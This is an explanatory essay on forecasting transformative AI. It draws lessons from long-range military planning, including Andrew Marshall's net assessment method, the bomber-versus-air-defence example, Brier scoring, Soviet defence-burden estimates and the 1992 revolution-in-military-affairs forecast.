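# What Long-Range Military Planning Teaches About Forecasting Transformative AI

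## What do military planners forecast, and why compare it with AI?

Long-range military planners decide now what armed forces will need in ten to thirty years, so they have to guess what technology will allow and how rivals will use it. Defence ministries have done this continuously since the end of the Second World War, most elaborately in the United States. People who try to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economies, science and war on the scale of the industrial revolution, face a similar problem with a much shorter record to learn from. The military record covers about eighty years, and historians can check parts of it.

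### The planner's problem

The United States designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, and then sent them to Iraq and Afghanistan. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a former US Secretary of the Navy's study of prediction, reports that the Abrams tank burned a great deal of fuel in places where fuel was hard to deliver, and that roadside bombs were a serious danger to tanks and an even greater one to armoured personnel carriers. The engineers understood tanks well enough, but planners had wrongly forecast where, and against whom, the army would use them.

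Military planners have to forecast far ahead because weapons take so long to build. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, estimates that a major American system usually takes about two decades to go from first concept to first fielding, after ten or more years of basic science. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the costliest programmes take an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability, and it expects that average to rise. The figures probably differ because Kott counts from an earlier starting point. The vehicle or aircraft then serves for decades more. The long forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, therefore comes from the production schedule, not from planners' confidence in their foresight. Such confidence would have been misplaced. By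 Danzig's count, American planners in 1990 failed to anticipate the breakup of the Soviet Union, China's rapid rise, Japan's long stagnation, an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and their own country's invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

Rivals make forecasting harder by hiding what they are doing. Sherman Kent, who helped build the CIA's system of national estimates, observed that the facts an analyst most wants are the ones the other state guards most closely. Some of those facts do not exist yet, because the other government has not decided what to do. Secrecy on one's own side can also mislead analysts. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) recounts how analysts at RAND, a research corporation with close ties to the US Air Force, overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat in the 1950s. Soviet long-range bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have reached the United States,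 but the handful of American intelligence officers who knew this could not tell RAND.

Rivals also react. If one army buys tanks, its opponent has a reason to buy cheap anti-tank missiles, which gives the first army a reason to fit costly protection to its tanks and buy fewer of them. A forecast that assumes the opponent won't respond will miss this, and an opponent who knows a forecast is good has a reason to make it fail. Danzig compares this with the stock market, where thousands of well-paid analysts study players who nearly all want the same thing, and still very few beat the average for long. Those analysts work from regulated disclosures, while military forecasters have to deal with disinformation instead.

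Finally, wars are too rare for planners to learn quickly from them. In *Two Lectures*, Murray (2002) borrows the historian Michael Howard's comparison of officers to a surgeon who stops operating for twenty or thirty years, reads books and practises on rubber dummies, then returns to live patients. An officer can spend a whole career preparing for a kind of war that never comes, and so never learn whether the preparation was any good.

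### Four tools with a common home

After 1945 the United States kept a large standing force in peacetime for the first time in its history, and a large defence bureaucracy grew up around it. The main tools of long-range planning took their modern form in the Department of Defense and at RAND.

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of two or more competitors that weighs how their strengths, habits and reactions affect one another. "Net" has the same sense as in "net profit", because the analyst sets American plans against Soviet ones and asks what is left over. Net assessment grew out of studies from the 1950s and 1960s, and the Pentagon has had an Office of Net Assessment since 1973.

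A scenario is a description of a possible future that planners use to test their plans. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made scenarios a standard tool for thinking about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell later adapted them for business planning.

War games are exercises in which people play opposing sides and their decisions shape what happens next. They are much older than RAND. Murray credits games at the US Naval War College between the world wars with helping the Navy develop a doctrine for aircraft carriers before it had any carriers in operation. After 1945, analysts adapted war games to nuclear crises, which nobody had experienced.

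Technology forecasters predict what machines will be able to do and when. They either extend a measured past rate of change (trend extrapolation) or ask experts. The best-known way to ask experts is the Delphi method, which RAND devised to study how technology changes war. Experts give anonymous estimates over repeated rounds and see the group's answers between rounds.

### Transformative AI and AGI

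The term transformative AI comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which set out the thinking of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He meant AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who met this definition misunderstood it, partly because of loose talk about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far milder. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several versions of the definition and finds that none settles what would count. It is much harder to say at what point AI's consequences would equal those of the steam engine than to picture AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs.

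Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The term has too many definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition that suits their own plans. It also describes a dispute in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that was general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasters use several definitions, and has to state for each forecasting model whether it predicts human-level ability or the larger transformation.

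Some researchers have tried to make AGI measurable. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, divides these into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar breakdown of human abilities for the same reason, that people can't tell how near a goal is until they have decided how to measure it. These schemes let people make forecasts about AGI that can be checked, but different forecasters can still use the term to mean different things.

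### What AI can do, and what that does to power

AGI is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI, as AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* explains, is defined by its effects, including those on state power and international security. Forecasts differ in the same way. A capability forecast is about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. A power forecast is about how those capabilities will change the balance of power, meaning the relative ability of states to get their way against each other, by force or otherwise. Someone who gets the capability forecast right may still get the power forecast wrong.

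In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet, an early theorist of air war, argued that aircraft would fly over armies and wreck industrial cities, and that the sight of a single enemy aeroplane would start a panic. His capability forecast was very good, since within twenty-five years bombers had destroyed large parts of many German and Japanese cities. His power forecast was poor. He expected armies and navies to lose their importance, but Jensen and Hollenbeck point out in War on the Rocks' *The Futures Problem* that air power rarely decided anything alone. Even the aircraft that dropped the atomic bombs on Japan took off from islands that amphibious forces had first captured. Douhet also misjudged how civilians behave under bombing.

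Mistakes of this kind can last because no peacetime test exposes them. Murray notes that American airmen could not prove their theories before combat, and that by the time combat came the theories had become dogma. Crews then had to learn the same lessons several times over, and many lives were lost. According to Modern War Institute's *The Late Twentieth Century*, many civilian and military leaders after 1945 again expected advanced technology to bring a lasting strategic advantage, until the wars in Korea and Vietnam convinced many of them otherwise.

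Military power is hard to assess even in the present. Bracken cites the journalist John Gunther, who interviewed leaders across Asia and beyond in the summer of 1941 and reported as common knowledge that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Within months, the war showed that Britain was a distant third, behind the United States and Japan. Gunther's claim had been out of date for an unknown number of years before the war tested it, whereas a laboratory can test an AI model's abilities right away.

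### How to judge a forecast

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if its wording is clear enough to check afterwards. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the text, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

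That estimate had an event and a date but no numerical probability. Many AGI forecasts, such as "a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2035", give a probability and a date, but people don't agree on what would count as AGI.

Numerical forecasts can be checked first for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A single battle shows little, because a general who gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning and loses may have judged badly or had bad luck. But if generals say 70 per cent before a hundred battles, they should win about seventy. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) ran this check on nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly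 about present facts, so they measure intuition and are weak evidence of what a staff would produce in a month of work. But the officials were even more overconfident on the smaller set of questions about the future.

Calibration alone is too easy to satisfy. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say "30 per cent" every morning and be perfectly calibrated and no help at all. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, also gives credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

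Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose an analyst makes three forecasts for the coming year:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival tests a new missile | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| Two named states sign an arms treaty | 0.3 | did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
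| A named government falls | 0.8 | did not happen (0) | 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.74, and dividing by three gives 0.247. An analyst who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent each time would have scored 0.250. The two good forecasts barely improved on that because squaring penalises a confident miss so heavily. Friedman's officials averaged 0.280, worse than if they had always answered 50 per cent. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out what they knew. Yugoslavia was not attacked in 1951, so the estimate scores 0.04 if read as 20 per cent and 0.64 if read as 80 per cent.

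The method requires many forecasts that resolve. Questions about AI capabilities can provide them, but the balance of power shifts rarely and slowly, and a forecaster may see only one or two shifts in a lifetime.

### Prediction, scenario, diagnosis

Much of what planners write is what Danzig calls foresight, as distinct from prediction. A prediction is a claim that a particular thing will happen, with some probability, by some date. Foresight identifies the variables that matter and a range of ways they might turn out, so a Brier score would be the wrong test for it.

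Scenarios are a tool of foresight, so they should be judged by whether they improve preparation, for example by exposing a weakness in a plan while there is time to fix it, rather than by whether they come true. The usual mistake is to treat a scenario as a prediction. In the 1960s, Robert McNamara's Pentagon measured most of its investments against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, on the theory that forces fit for that could handle anything smaller. Other contingencies got some attention, but the system gave people few reasons to dwell on them. *The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes a similar problem in writing about AI, where policymakers use fictional scenarios to predict what the technology will do.

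Andrew Marshall directed the Office of Net Assessment for over forty years. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an essay on applying his methods to AI and other fields, quotes him as saying that a net assessment is "intended to be diagnostic". A diagnosis in this sense is a claim about how a competition works now. It was meant to show where each side was efficient or wasteful, while others chose the policy. Bracken's example is that Soviet weapons money went disproportionately to the design bureaus with political clout or prestige, so anyone who saw a master plan in the resulting arsenal misread it. Such a diagnosis can be judged by whether it was true, whether others had missed it, and whether the rival went on behaving as it implied. The last test matters because a diagnosis that implied nothing about anyone's later behaviour would be impossible to get wrong.

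### How far the comparison holds

AI forecasters face the same main difficulties as military planners. States and companies compete over AI, respond to each other's moves and conceal some of what they have. Decisions about chip factories, export rules or military organisation will have effects for decades, long after the forecasts behind them are out of date.

AI development also differs greatly from weapons development. GPT-5 came out less than two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored thirty points higher on the scale in *A Definition of AGI*, while a major American weapon programme takes over twelve years to deliver anything. Private firms lead the work on AI, so a method built to study ministries and general staffs has to be applied to companies that answer to investors and sell to the public. AI may also speed up its own development, as tanks never could, because systems that write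 code and run experiments can shorten the work on their successors.

It isn't clear whether these differences make AI harder or easier to forecast. Fast progress makes trend lines go out of date sooner, but it also means that forecasts resolve in months, so AI forecasters could learn from their errors faster than any Cold War planner could. How well the military methods would work for AI depends largely on why they worked, where they did. If they succeeded because the Soviet Union was slow and heavily bureaucratic, as Danzig suspects of much Cold War forecasting, they should do badly on AI. But the speed of AI progress should matter less if they succeeded by making people study a rival they would otherwise have imagined as a copy of themselves.

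## How is a net assessment made?

Much of the method comes from a problem Andrew Marshall faced at RAND, where he worked for more than twenty years before he ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, were trying to forecast what forces the Soviet Union would have in five to seven years. The usual approach was to treat the Soviet state as a single rational actor that chose the best means to its goals, and then ask what a sensible planner in Moscow would build. In practice, American analysts easily ended up describing what a sensible planner in their own government would build. This is mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as one's own side does.

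### Why Marshall gave up on the rational actor

Soviet forces did not look like the work of such a planner. Americans worried most about long-range attack, but the Soviets concentrated at first on countries near their borders (*National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, The Strategy Bridge, 2022). Part of the reason is that the Soviet Ground Forces initially controlled the strategic missiles and did not share the US Air Force's interest in striking other continents (Balzer, 2024).

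Marshall found a better account of such behaviour in research on business firms. Schutte (2015), in *Casting Net Assessment*, a biographical study of Marshall's early career, traces the influence of Herbert Simon, James March and Richard Cyert. Simon and March argued that people in organisations know too little to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Cyert and March described what a firm does as the outcome of conflicting interests inside it. In 1963 Marshall and Loftus applied these ideas to Soviet forces between 1946 and 1961, and concluded that a bureaucracy had produced them, not a small group of strategists. By the late 1960s Marshall had four working propositions:

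- The separate parts of a military establishment strongly shape its forces to suit their own interests.
- Soviet secrecy makes this even truer of the Soviet Union than of Western countries.
- Parts of the Soviet military try to keep their shares of the budget, and fairly often succeed.
- The mechanics of the budget process have a large effect on which forces a country ends up with.

An analyst can use these to forecast. If the third is right, this decade's budget shares are a good first guess at the Soviet forces of the next decade, whatever the Americans do in the meantime. Marshall therefore distrusted the "action-reaction" theory of the arms race, in which each superpower's purchases closely follow the other's. In his 1972 RAND paper, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, he called the usual versions of that theory either demonstrably false or highly questionable. He wrote that nearly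 all the more serious classified studies showed a slower and more complicated process. He thought rivals do react to each other, but late, and through organisations that have their own habits and their own reasons to prefer one response to another.

His case is stronger for weapons programmes than for crises. In *Competitive Strategies*, a chapter that proposes using Marshall's ideas against the spread of nuclear and other strategic weapons, Andre notes that American officials expected Soviet leaders to act rationally when it really mattered, and thinks the peaceful end of several crises generally supported that expectation. A few leaders can decide within days to back down, but building a missile force takes many offices and many annual budgets, which gives bureaucracy far more room to shape it.

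### The break with systems analysis

Marshall also disagreed with his own colleagues about systems analysis. RAND economists brought the method with them when Robert McNamara became defence secretary in 1961 and hired them. Using it, an analyst fixes a task, such as destroying a certain set of targets, and compares the cost of each way of doing it. This is a sensible way to choose between two aircraft that do the same thing. According to Schutte, Marshall complained that it led people to ask the wrong question. In a competition that lasts for decades, buying an aircraft is one move among many, and planners have to ask how the other side will respond and whether they would welcome that response.

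Bracken also objects, on more technical grounds, that optimisation works only on problems that already have a clear structure, and most of the problems that reach a net assessor don't have one yet. The big models also tended to leave out bureaucratic behaviour and to hide how uncertain the links between their variables were. Net assessors prefer, in his phrase, to "model simple and think complex". He says game theory never proved very useful in this work either. Economists stayed in the field, though. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, still counted two schools of thought about how the competition worked, one that borrowed from business planning and one that kept to economics.

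The 1972 paper turned Marshall's complaints into a research programme. He argued that the arms competition would continue regardless of the arms-control talks then under way. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the size of its strategic forces, and the Americans could no longer expect to lead in every important technology. They were also spending heavily to guard against unlikely dangers. Marshall wanted planners to ask where the United States had an advantage, what problems the Soviets had, and how to steer the competition towards areas that were cheap for the United States and expensive for the Soviets. Money the Soviets spent in those areas could not go towards something more threatening. According to Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, Marshall thought the Pentagon should work out which strategy would be advantageous in an area before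 choosing a weapon for it.

### From the question to the diagnosis

No official manual fixes the order of work. In *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010), Skypek, who interviewed members of Marshall's staff, builds an assessment from trends, military doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios, and says the order is up to the assessor. Bracken instead describes six perspectives: how the two sides' strategies interact, long spans of time, important questions that nobody has studied, bureaucratic behaviour, asymmetries, and the many parts that any strategy must have. Together, the two accounts suggest a sequence of six steps, which the American bomber force illustrates.

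Even after both superpowers had long-range missiles, which were faster than bombers and far harder to stop, the United States had a reason to keep paying for bombers. They led the Soviet Union to spend money on air defence. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary for most of the 1980s, told Congress that the bombers' ability to penetrate Soviet airspace was an example of successful long-term competition.

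The assessor begins by choosing the competition and its time span. An assessment may cover a region, such as Central Europe, or a kind of warfare, such as the nuclear balance. The scenarios usually run twenty to twenty-five years ahead, because slow changes are easy to miss from one year to the next. In 2006, Bracken gave the example of China's missiles facing Taiwan, which had grown from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years, with only small changes in any one year. The choice of question matters as much as the span. In the 1970s Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's leading experts on how a nuclear war would end. When an official challenged him, he replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days, more thought than the whole department had given it. For the bombers, the natural competition is between American aircraft and Soviet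 air defences, over the decades when both would be in service.

Analysts then choose what to measure. Marshall argued in 1966 that counting weapons evades the problem, because a count doesn't show how well one force can deal with another. He pointed to 1940, when the Germans beat French and British forces that were about equal to theirs on paper. A count would also compare American bombers with Soviet bombers, although the two were never going to fight each other. More useful measures are the share of American bombers likely to get through and what each side spends every year to attack or defend. Cost was central from the first national net assessment, which President Nixon ordered in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973). It was to compare what the two countries spent to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. Marshall had already warned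 that Soviet spending was very hard to compare with American spending.

The assessor then describes each side's trends, doctrine and asymmetries. Trends matter partly because they can combine suddenly. Skypek imagines a country, Green, that spends ten years buying combat aircraft but cannot afford precision weapons for them. Then its economy grows, it buys the weapons, and its neighbour Orange soon faces a new balance of air power. Asymmetries, the lasting differences between competitors, are harder to see because people tend to study rivals who resemble them. In the 1970s, General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and bought the same steel, and missed Toyota. In the bomber case, the United States led in modern aircraft, while the Soviet Union had a separate air-defence service that held a leading place in its military and had no American equivalent. Balzer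 reports that Loftus and Marshall also thought the German invasion had made the Soviets inclined to invest heavily in defending their territory against air attack.

At the fourth step the assessor asks how the organisations on each side will behave, and here the bomber argument departs most from the rational-actor model. Marshall's propositions suggest that a powerful service will defend its budget, and that every new American bomber gives it another reason to ask for radars, interceptors and missiles. A single rational planner in Moscow might instead have noticed that air defences could not save the country from missiles, and cut spending on those defences. The assessor also has to consider the interests of the American services. In the early 1980s the US Air Force supported a mixture of penetrating bombers and cruise missiles because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rationale for Strategic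 Bomber Development* put it, such a force "applies maximum stress on Soviet air defenses". The Air Force also wanted bombers, although its argument may well have been true.

The assessor has to follow the competition through several moves to judge the net result. The Pentagon's later version of the method required at least an American move, a Soviet response and an American counter-response. The United States might field a new bomber, the Soviets might improve their defences, and the Americans might then change their aircraft or tactics so that the new defences were soon out of date. War games can test such a sequence, with a Red team, a Blue team and a neutral control team. Andre lists several ways the United States could gain from this kind of competition. The Soviets might put money into defensive forces instead of offensive ones, keep fixed air defences that the Americans could beat fairly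 easily, or have to replace equipment early because the Americans kept modernising.

Net assessors seldom write their reasoning as a formula, but a simple one makes the bomber argument easier to inspect. It favours keeping the bombers if

V + w × (D − D₀) > C

Here C is the yearly cost of the bombers, and V is their direct military value, measured by what it would cost to do the same job another way. D is what the Soviets spend on air defence, and D₀ is what they would spend without the bombers. The weight w is what each unit of diverted Soviet money is worth to the United States. It is high if the Soviets would otherwise have spent the money on missiles aimed at America, and low if they would have spent it on tractors.

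In an invented example, the bombers cost 10 and missiles could do their job for 7, so a systems analyst who compared only V with C would scrap the bombers. But suppose the Soviets spend 20 on air defence and would spend only 12 without the bombers. If each diverted unit is worth half a unit to the United States, the left side is 7 + 0.5 × 8 = 11, which is more than the bombers' cost of 10, so they are worth keeping. If the Soviets would have spent 18 without the bombers, the left side is only 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 8, and the bombers are not worth keeping.

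A net assessment takes into account that the Soviets built some of their interceptors and radars instead of missiles. Someone who only counted weapons would have missed this, recorded every interceptor and radar as a Soviet strength, and seen a larger number of them as bad news.

The weak point is D₀, which nobody can observe. If, as Loftus and Marshall thought, the memory of invasion and a powerful service made the Soviets keen on air defence, they were likely to respond to American bombers, but also to spend a good deal on air defence without them. Total Soviet spending, however large, would therefore not show how much of it the bombers caused. A change in Soviet spending after an American decision to build, cancel or delay a bomber would be better evidence, though even that would be hard to interpret if Soviet budgets moved as slowly as Marshall believed.

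The last step is to name the problems and opportunities. For the bombers, the opportunity is that modernising them regularly might keep the Soviets spending on defence. The problem is that the United States might pay more for this effect than it is worth, or that the defences might become good enough to stop the aircraft. The final report should also cover other countries' reactions and open questions. The assessor does not tell the secretary which bomber to buy.

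### Why it stops at a diagnosis

In his 1972 paper, Marshall wanted the United States to adopt a strategy. By April 1973, when he was setting up net assessment inside the government, he had narrowed the assessor's job to focus on diagnosis. His memorandum, quoted by Skypek, listed four questions: whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting better or worse, and what caused it. Choosing the strategy is left to policymakers, with good reason, because an analyst who has recommended a bomber has a stake in finding, five years later, that it is working. In Bracken's account, the assessor can still say what a good strategy would need, including the people, organisations and technology to carry it out. A "strong military second to none" is not enough, because it leaves open who gets what and how they would fight.

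Marshall also had to explain why the government needed net assessments when it already had intelligence estimates. An intelligence estimate covers only the rival. It might describe Soviet radars and interceptors in detail, but whether those defences are a threat, a nuisance or a welcome waste of Soviet money depends on American aircraft, plans and costs, which intelligence analysts don't normally study. A net assessment compares both sides' forces, programmes and policies. This is difficult because intelligence agencies and armed services each guard their own information, a problem that had also hampered the RAND analysts who misjudged the Soviet bomber force.

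Assessing one's own side candidly also provokes opposition. In 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that net assessment was ill-defined and that civilians should not assess military matters. Everyone else consulted accepted the proposed process, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. But the armed services kept some power to obstruct assessments, because a civilian office depends on them for candid reports about their own weaknesses.

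### Assessing a single technology

A full net assessment covers a whole competition. In *Net Technical Assessment* (2024), Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran of RAND adapt the approach for the Department of Defense to assess one area of technology at a time. The analyst first describes the state of the art, then measures how the competing countries stand relative to each other. Finally, the analyst identifies ways to use the technology for strategically important military objectives and assesses how much each would help.

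Analysts use scenarios to connect the technology to a country's objectives. With small armed drones, for example, an analyst would establish what the best ones can do and which countries can make them, then work through a task such as stopping an invasion fleet to see whether the drones would change the result. How much a country gains depends on whether the technology helps with what it needs to do, so the country ranked first could gain little and the one ranked second could gain a great deal.

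The Pentagon's Office of Net Technical Assessment attempted something similar around 1970. It compared American and Soviet systems but, as Skypek notes, did not address the larger questions of American strategy. Schmid and colleagues try to address those questions in their final stage, and they keep Marshall's interest in the bureaucracies and institutions that decide what a country does with its inventions. They also start from capabilities that countries have demonstrated, which helps guard against exaggerated claims but risks underestimating a country whose technology is improving quickly.

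Studying a single technology is easier to organise, but it can leave out the most important effect. An assessor who studied only radar would have ranked Soviet and American radars and asked how many bombers each could detect. But the argument about the bombers depended on what else the Soviets would have bought, which a study of any one technology would not cover.

### Can anyone teach it, or test it?

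Critics can fairly say that net assessment is too loose to count as a method. Assessors choose their own questions, measures and techniques, so two competent people could assess the same competition and produce very different reports. Skypek, who admires net assessment, found no textbooks on it and says that people learn it mostly by apprenticeship. Marshall thought in 1972 that the necessary analytic methods did not yet exist, and that the most productive resource was "sustained hard intellectual effort". The early assessments also had visible flaws. A Department of Defense memorandum (1974) judged the message of a naval net assessment essentially correct but called its measures "still rather crude", and warned that anyone moderately expert could partly discredit them.

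Bracken describes net assessment as a practice, like business management, rather than an art or a science. Managers learn accounting, marketing and forecasting and get better at each, but they still have to use judgement. A net assessor can learn to look at longer spans of time, to ask how a rival's departments compete for money, and to notice which questions nobody is working on. Bracken also compares the work to investing, where everyone has roughly the same public information but some people make far more money from it than others.

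This is a good answer about how to teach net assessment, since students can practise each of those habits and teachers can correct them, but a much weaker one about how to test whether someone is good at it. Investors regularly find out how they have done, yet Danzig observed that even so, very few beat the average for long. Net assessors worked largely in secret on questions that might take twenty years to resolve, so one with poor judgement could have had a long and respected career.

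Outsiders can at least check whether the work is complete. Weinberger launched the Competitive Strategies Initiative in 1986 to spread Marshall's way of thinking through the Pentagon, and in 1990 Andre reviewed four major studies from it. He listed nine things that such analysis has to do, including diagnosing the current competition, working out Soviet goals and identifying likely countermoves, and examined how well each study had covered them. He recommended particular effort on choosing better measures, a problem raised in the naval memorandum sixteen years earlier.

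A complete study can still reach a false diagnosis, and only the rival's later behaviour can reveal the error. The bomber argument implied that the Soviets would keep paying for air defence even though missiles could get past it, and intelligence analysts could check whether they did. It also implied that the Soviets would have spent less on air defence if the United States had retired its bombers, but the United States never did, so this was never tested.

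## How good is the record of net assessment?

Some of the Office of Net Assessment's judgements are easier to check than the argument about the bombers. Its admirers usually point to three: that defence took a much larger share of Soviet output than the CIA believed, that precision weapons and computer networks were about to transform warfare, and that China would become the main military rival of the United States. The office was broadly right each time, but less reliable on details and dates. Most of its other work is still secret.

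### The Soviet defence burden

CIA studies up to the mid-1970s indicated that Soviet defence spending was 6 to 8 per cent of gross national product (GNP), roughly the value of everything the economy produced in a year. Marshall thought 10 to 20 per cent was much more likely. He explained why in a September 1975 letter to a congressional committee (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975).

He began by separating the size of the Soviet effort from its burden. To compare its size with that of the American effort, CIA analysts estimated what Soviet forces would cost in dollars. The burden is the strain on Soviet society, which analysts have to estimate in rubles, and Soviet officials set ruble prices with little regard to real costs. Military laboratories took the best scientists, for example, but the scientists' pay only partly reflected their ability. Factories that made both weapons and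 civilian goods reportedly allocated overheads by labour costs, which understated the cost of weapons because they needed more machinery and less labour. The education ministry paid 75,000 to 100,000 instructors, from outside the defence budget, to prepare young people for military service. New intelligence also suggested that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed, so its analysts had probably converted dollars into too few rubles.

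In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending. The British government revised its own figure that year, the defence secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1976). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency later agreed on still higher figures.

| Estimate | Share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| CIA, before the 1976 revision | 6–8% |
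| Marshall, September 1975 | 10–20% |
| CIA, 1976, for the years 1970–75 | 11–13% |
| British government, July 1976 | 11–12% |
| CIA and DIA, later, for the early 1970s | 12–14% |
| CIA and DIA, later, for the early 1980s | 15–17% |

Every later official figure falls inside Marshall's range and outside the CIA's old one. But his range was wide, and he attached no probability to it. By his own account, the CIA had already become much less confident in its low figure when he wrote, so he may have been only a year or so ahead of the agency.

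If Soviet factories were less efficient than the CIA had thought, the same tanks had cost the country more, so the heavier burden indicated a weak economy rather than a larger army. Estimates of the military's size came from a separate calculation. A CIA paper put the dollar cost of Soviet military programmes in 1983 at $235 billion, compared with American spending of $204 billion.

The burden also depends on the size of the whole economy, which the CIA put at 55 to 60 per cent of the American one. Marshall called this "total hokum". He paid for interviews with Soviet émigrés out of his own budget, because the intelligence agencies thought émigrés could not be trusted. The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Hand Behind American Foreign Policy*, an admiring review of a book about Marshall, puts the true size of the Soviet economy at 25 to 30 per cent of the American one and says that hindsight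 has proved him right. But if the economy was half as large as the CIA believed, and the CIA was right about military spending, the burden in the early 1980s was over 30 per cent, well above even Marshall's range. This calculation is too crude to trust, since Marshall himself warned that analysts cannot draw conclusions about burden from figures in dollars, but it shows how much the answer depends on the estimate of the economy. The Soviet collapse in 1991 supports Marshall's general view that the economy was weak and the military a heavy burden on it, but doesn't show whether that burden was 12 per cent or 25.

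Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, gives Marshall much less credit in The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (2014). He cites a declassified CIA study which found that, by the mid-1970s, the agency's publications had shown there was no reason to fear that the Soviet Union would become the leading economic power. He writes that Marshall consistently thought the Soviets used their resources more efficiently than the Americans did, but in the 1975 letter Marshall argued that Soviet arms production might be less efficient than people assumed. Desch also notes that in 1991 Marshall told a senior CIA official that the agency's estimates had been the main foundation for part of his office's work. This is less inconsistent with Marshall's criticism of the CIA than it seems, because in 1975 he had already accepted its dollar trends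 as reliable while rejecting its figures for the burden.

### The 1992 assessment of a revolution in warfare

The office's best-known forecast began with Soviet officers, who wrote in the 1970s and 1980s about a "reconnaissance-strike complex". It combined wide-area sensors, precision weapons, and automated command systems that connected the two quickly enough to hit a target soon after finding it. The officers worried that American weapons of this kind would cancel out the large Soviet investment in tanks. Marshall's staff noticed this and, as he later recalled, thought it would be useful to increase the worry by investing more in such weapons.

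In 1991 Andrew Marshall asked his military assistant, Andrew Krepinevich, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. In his assessment of July 1992, published ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002), Krepinevich concluded that a military revolution was under way, but that new technology alone would not complete it. In 1940 both France and Germany had tanks, aircraft and radios, and the Germans won because they had worked out a new way to use them together. By this analogy, Krepinevich thought the United States in 1992 was about where militaries had been in the early 1920s.

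Krepinevich assessed his own forecast in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2003. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), the think tank he had gone on to direct, prepared a longer review for Marshall's office, *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010). Barry Watts repeated its list of coming changes in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011), which examined how the forecast had turned out. Watts had served twice in Marshall's office, so none of these reviews was independent, but the reviewers did report their disappointments.

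| Claim in 1992 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Precision weapons will greatly increase what conventional forces can destroy | The guided share of American air weapons rose from 7–8% in Iraq in 1991 to 65–70% there in 2003 | Right |
| Networks will join sensors to weapons, so that forces can strike quickly | In 1991 American target lists took days to prepare; by 2003 some strikes took hours or minutes | Right, for the United States |
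| One side can gain a decisive advantage in information | American forces saw far more than their enemies, but insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could still hide | Partly right |
| Simultaneous strikes on vital targets may disable a state before its army is beaten | Yugoslavia gave way after weeks of bombing in 1999; Ukraine did not give way to Russian missiles | Mostly wrong so far |
| Tanks, manned aircraft and large warships will become less central | Armour stayed useful in Iraq and Afghanistan; Ukraine has destroyed costly Russian ships with drones | Mixed |
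| Weaker states will turn to insurgency, terrorism and cheap ways to keep stronger forces out | Insurgents fought American forces for years; China and Iran built missiles to keep ships away | Largely right |
| In ten years, a state like Iraq will "almost certainly" be more formidable than Iraq was in 1990 | The Iraqi army of 2003 used old tanks and had no air support | Wrong about the war that came |

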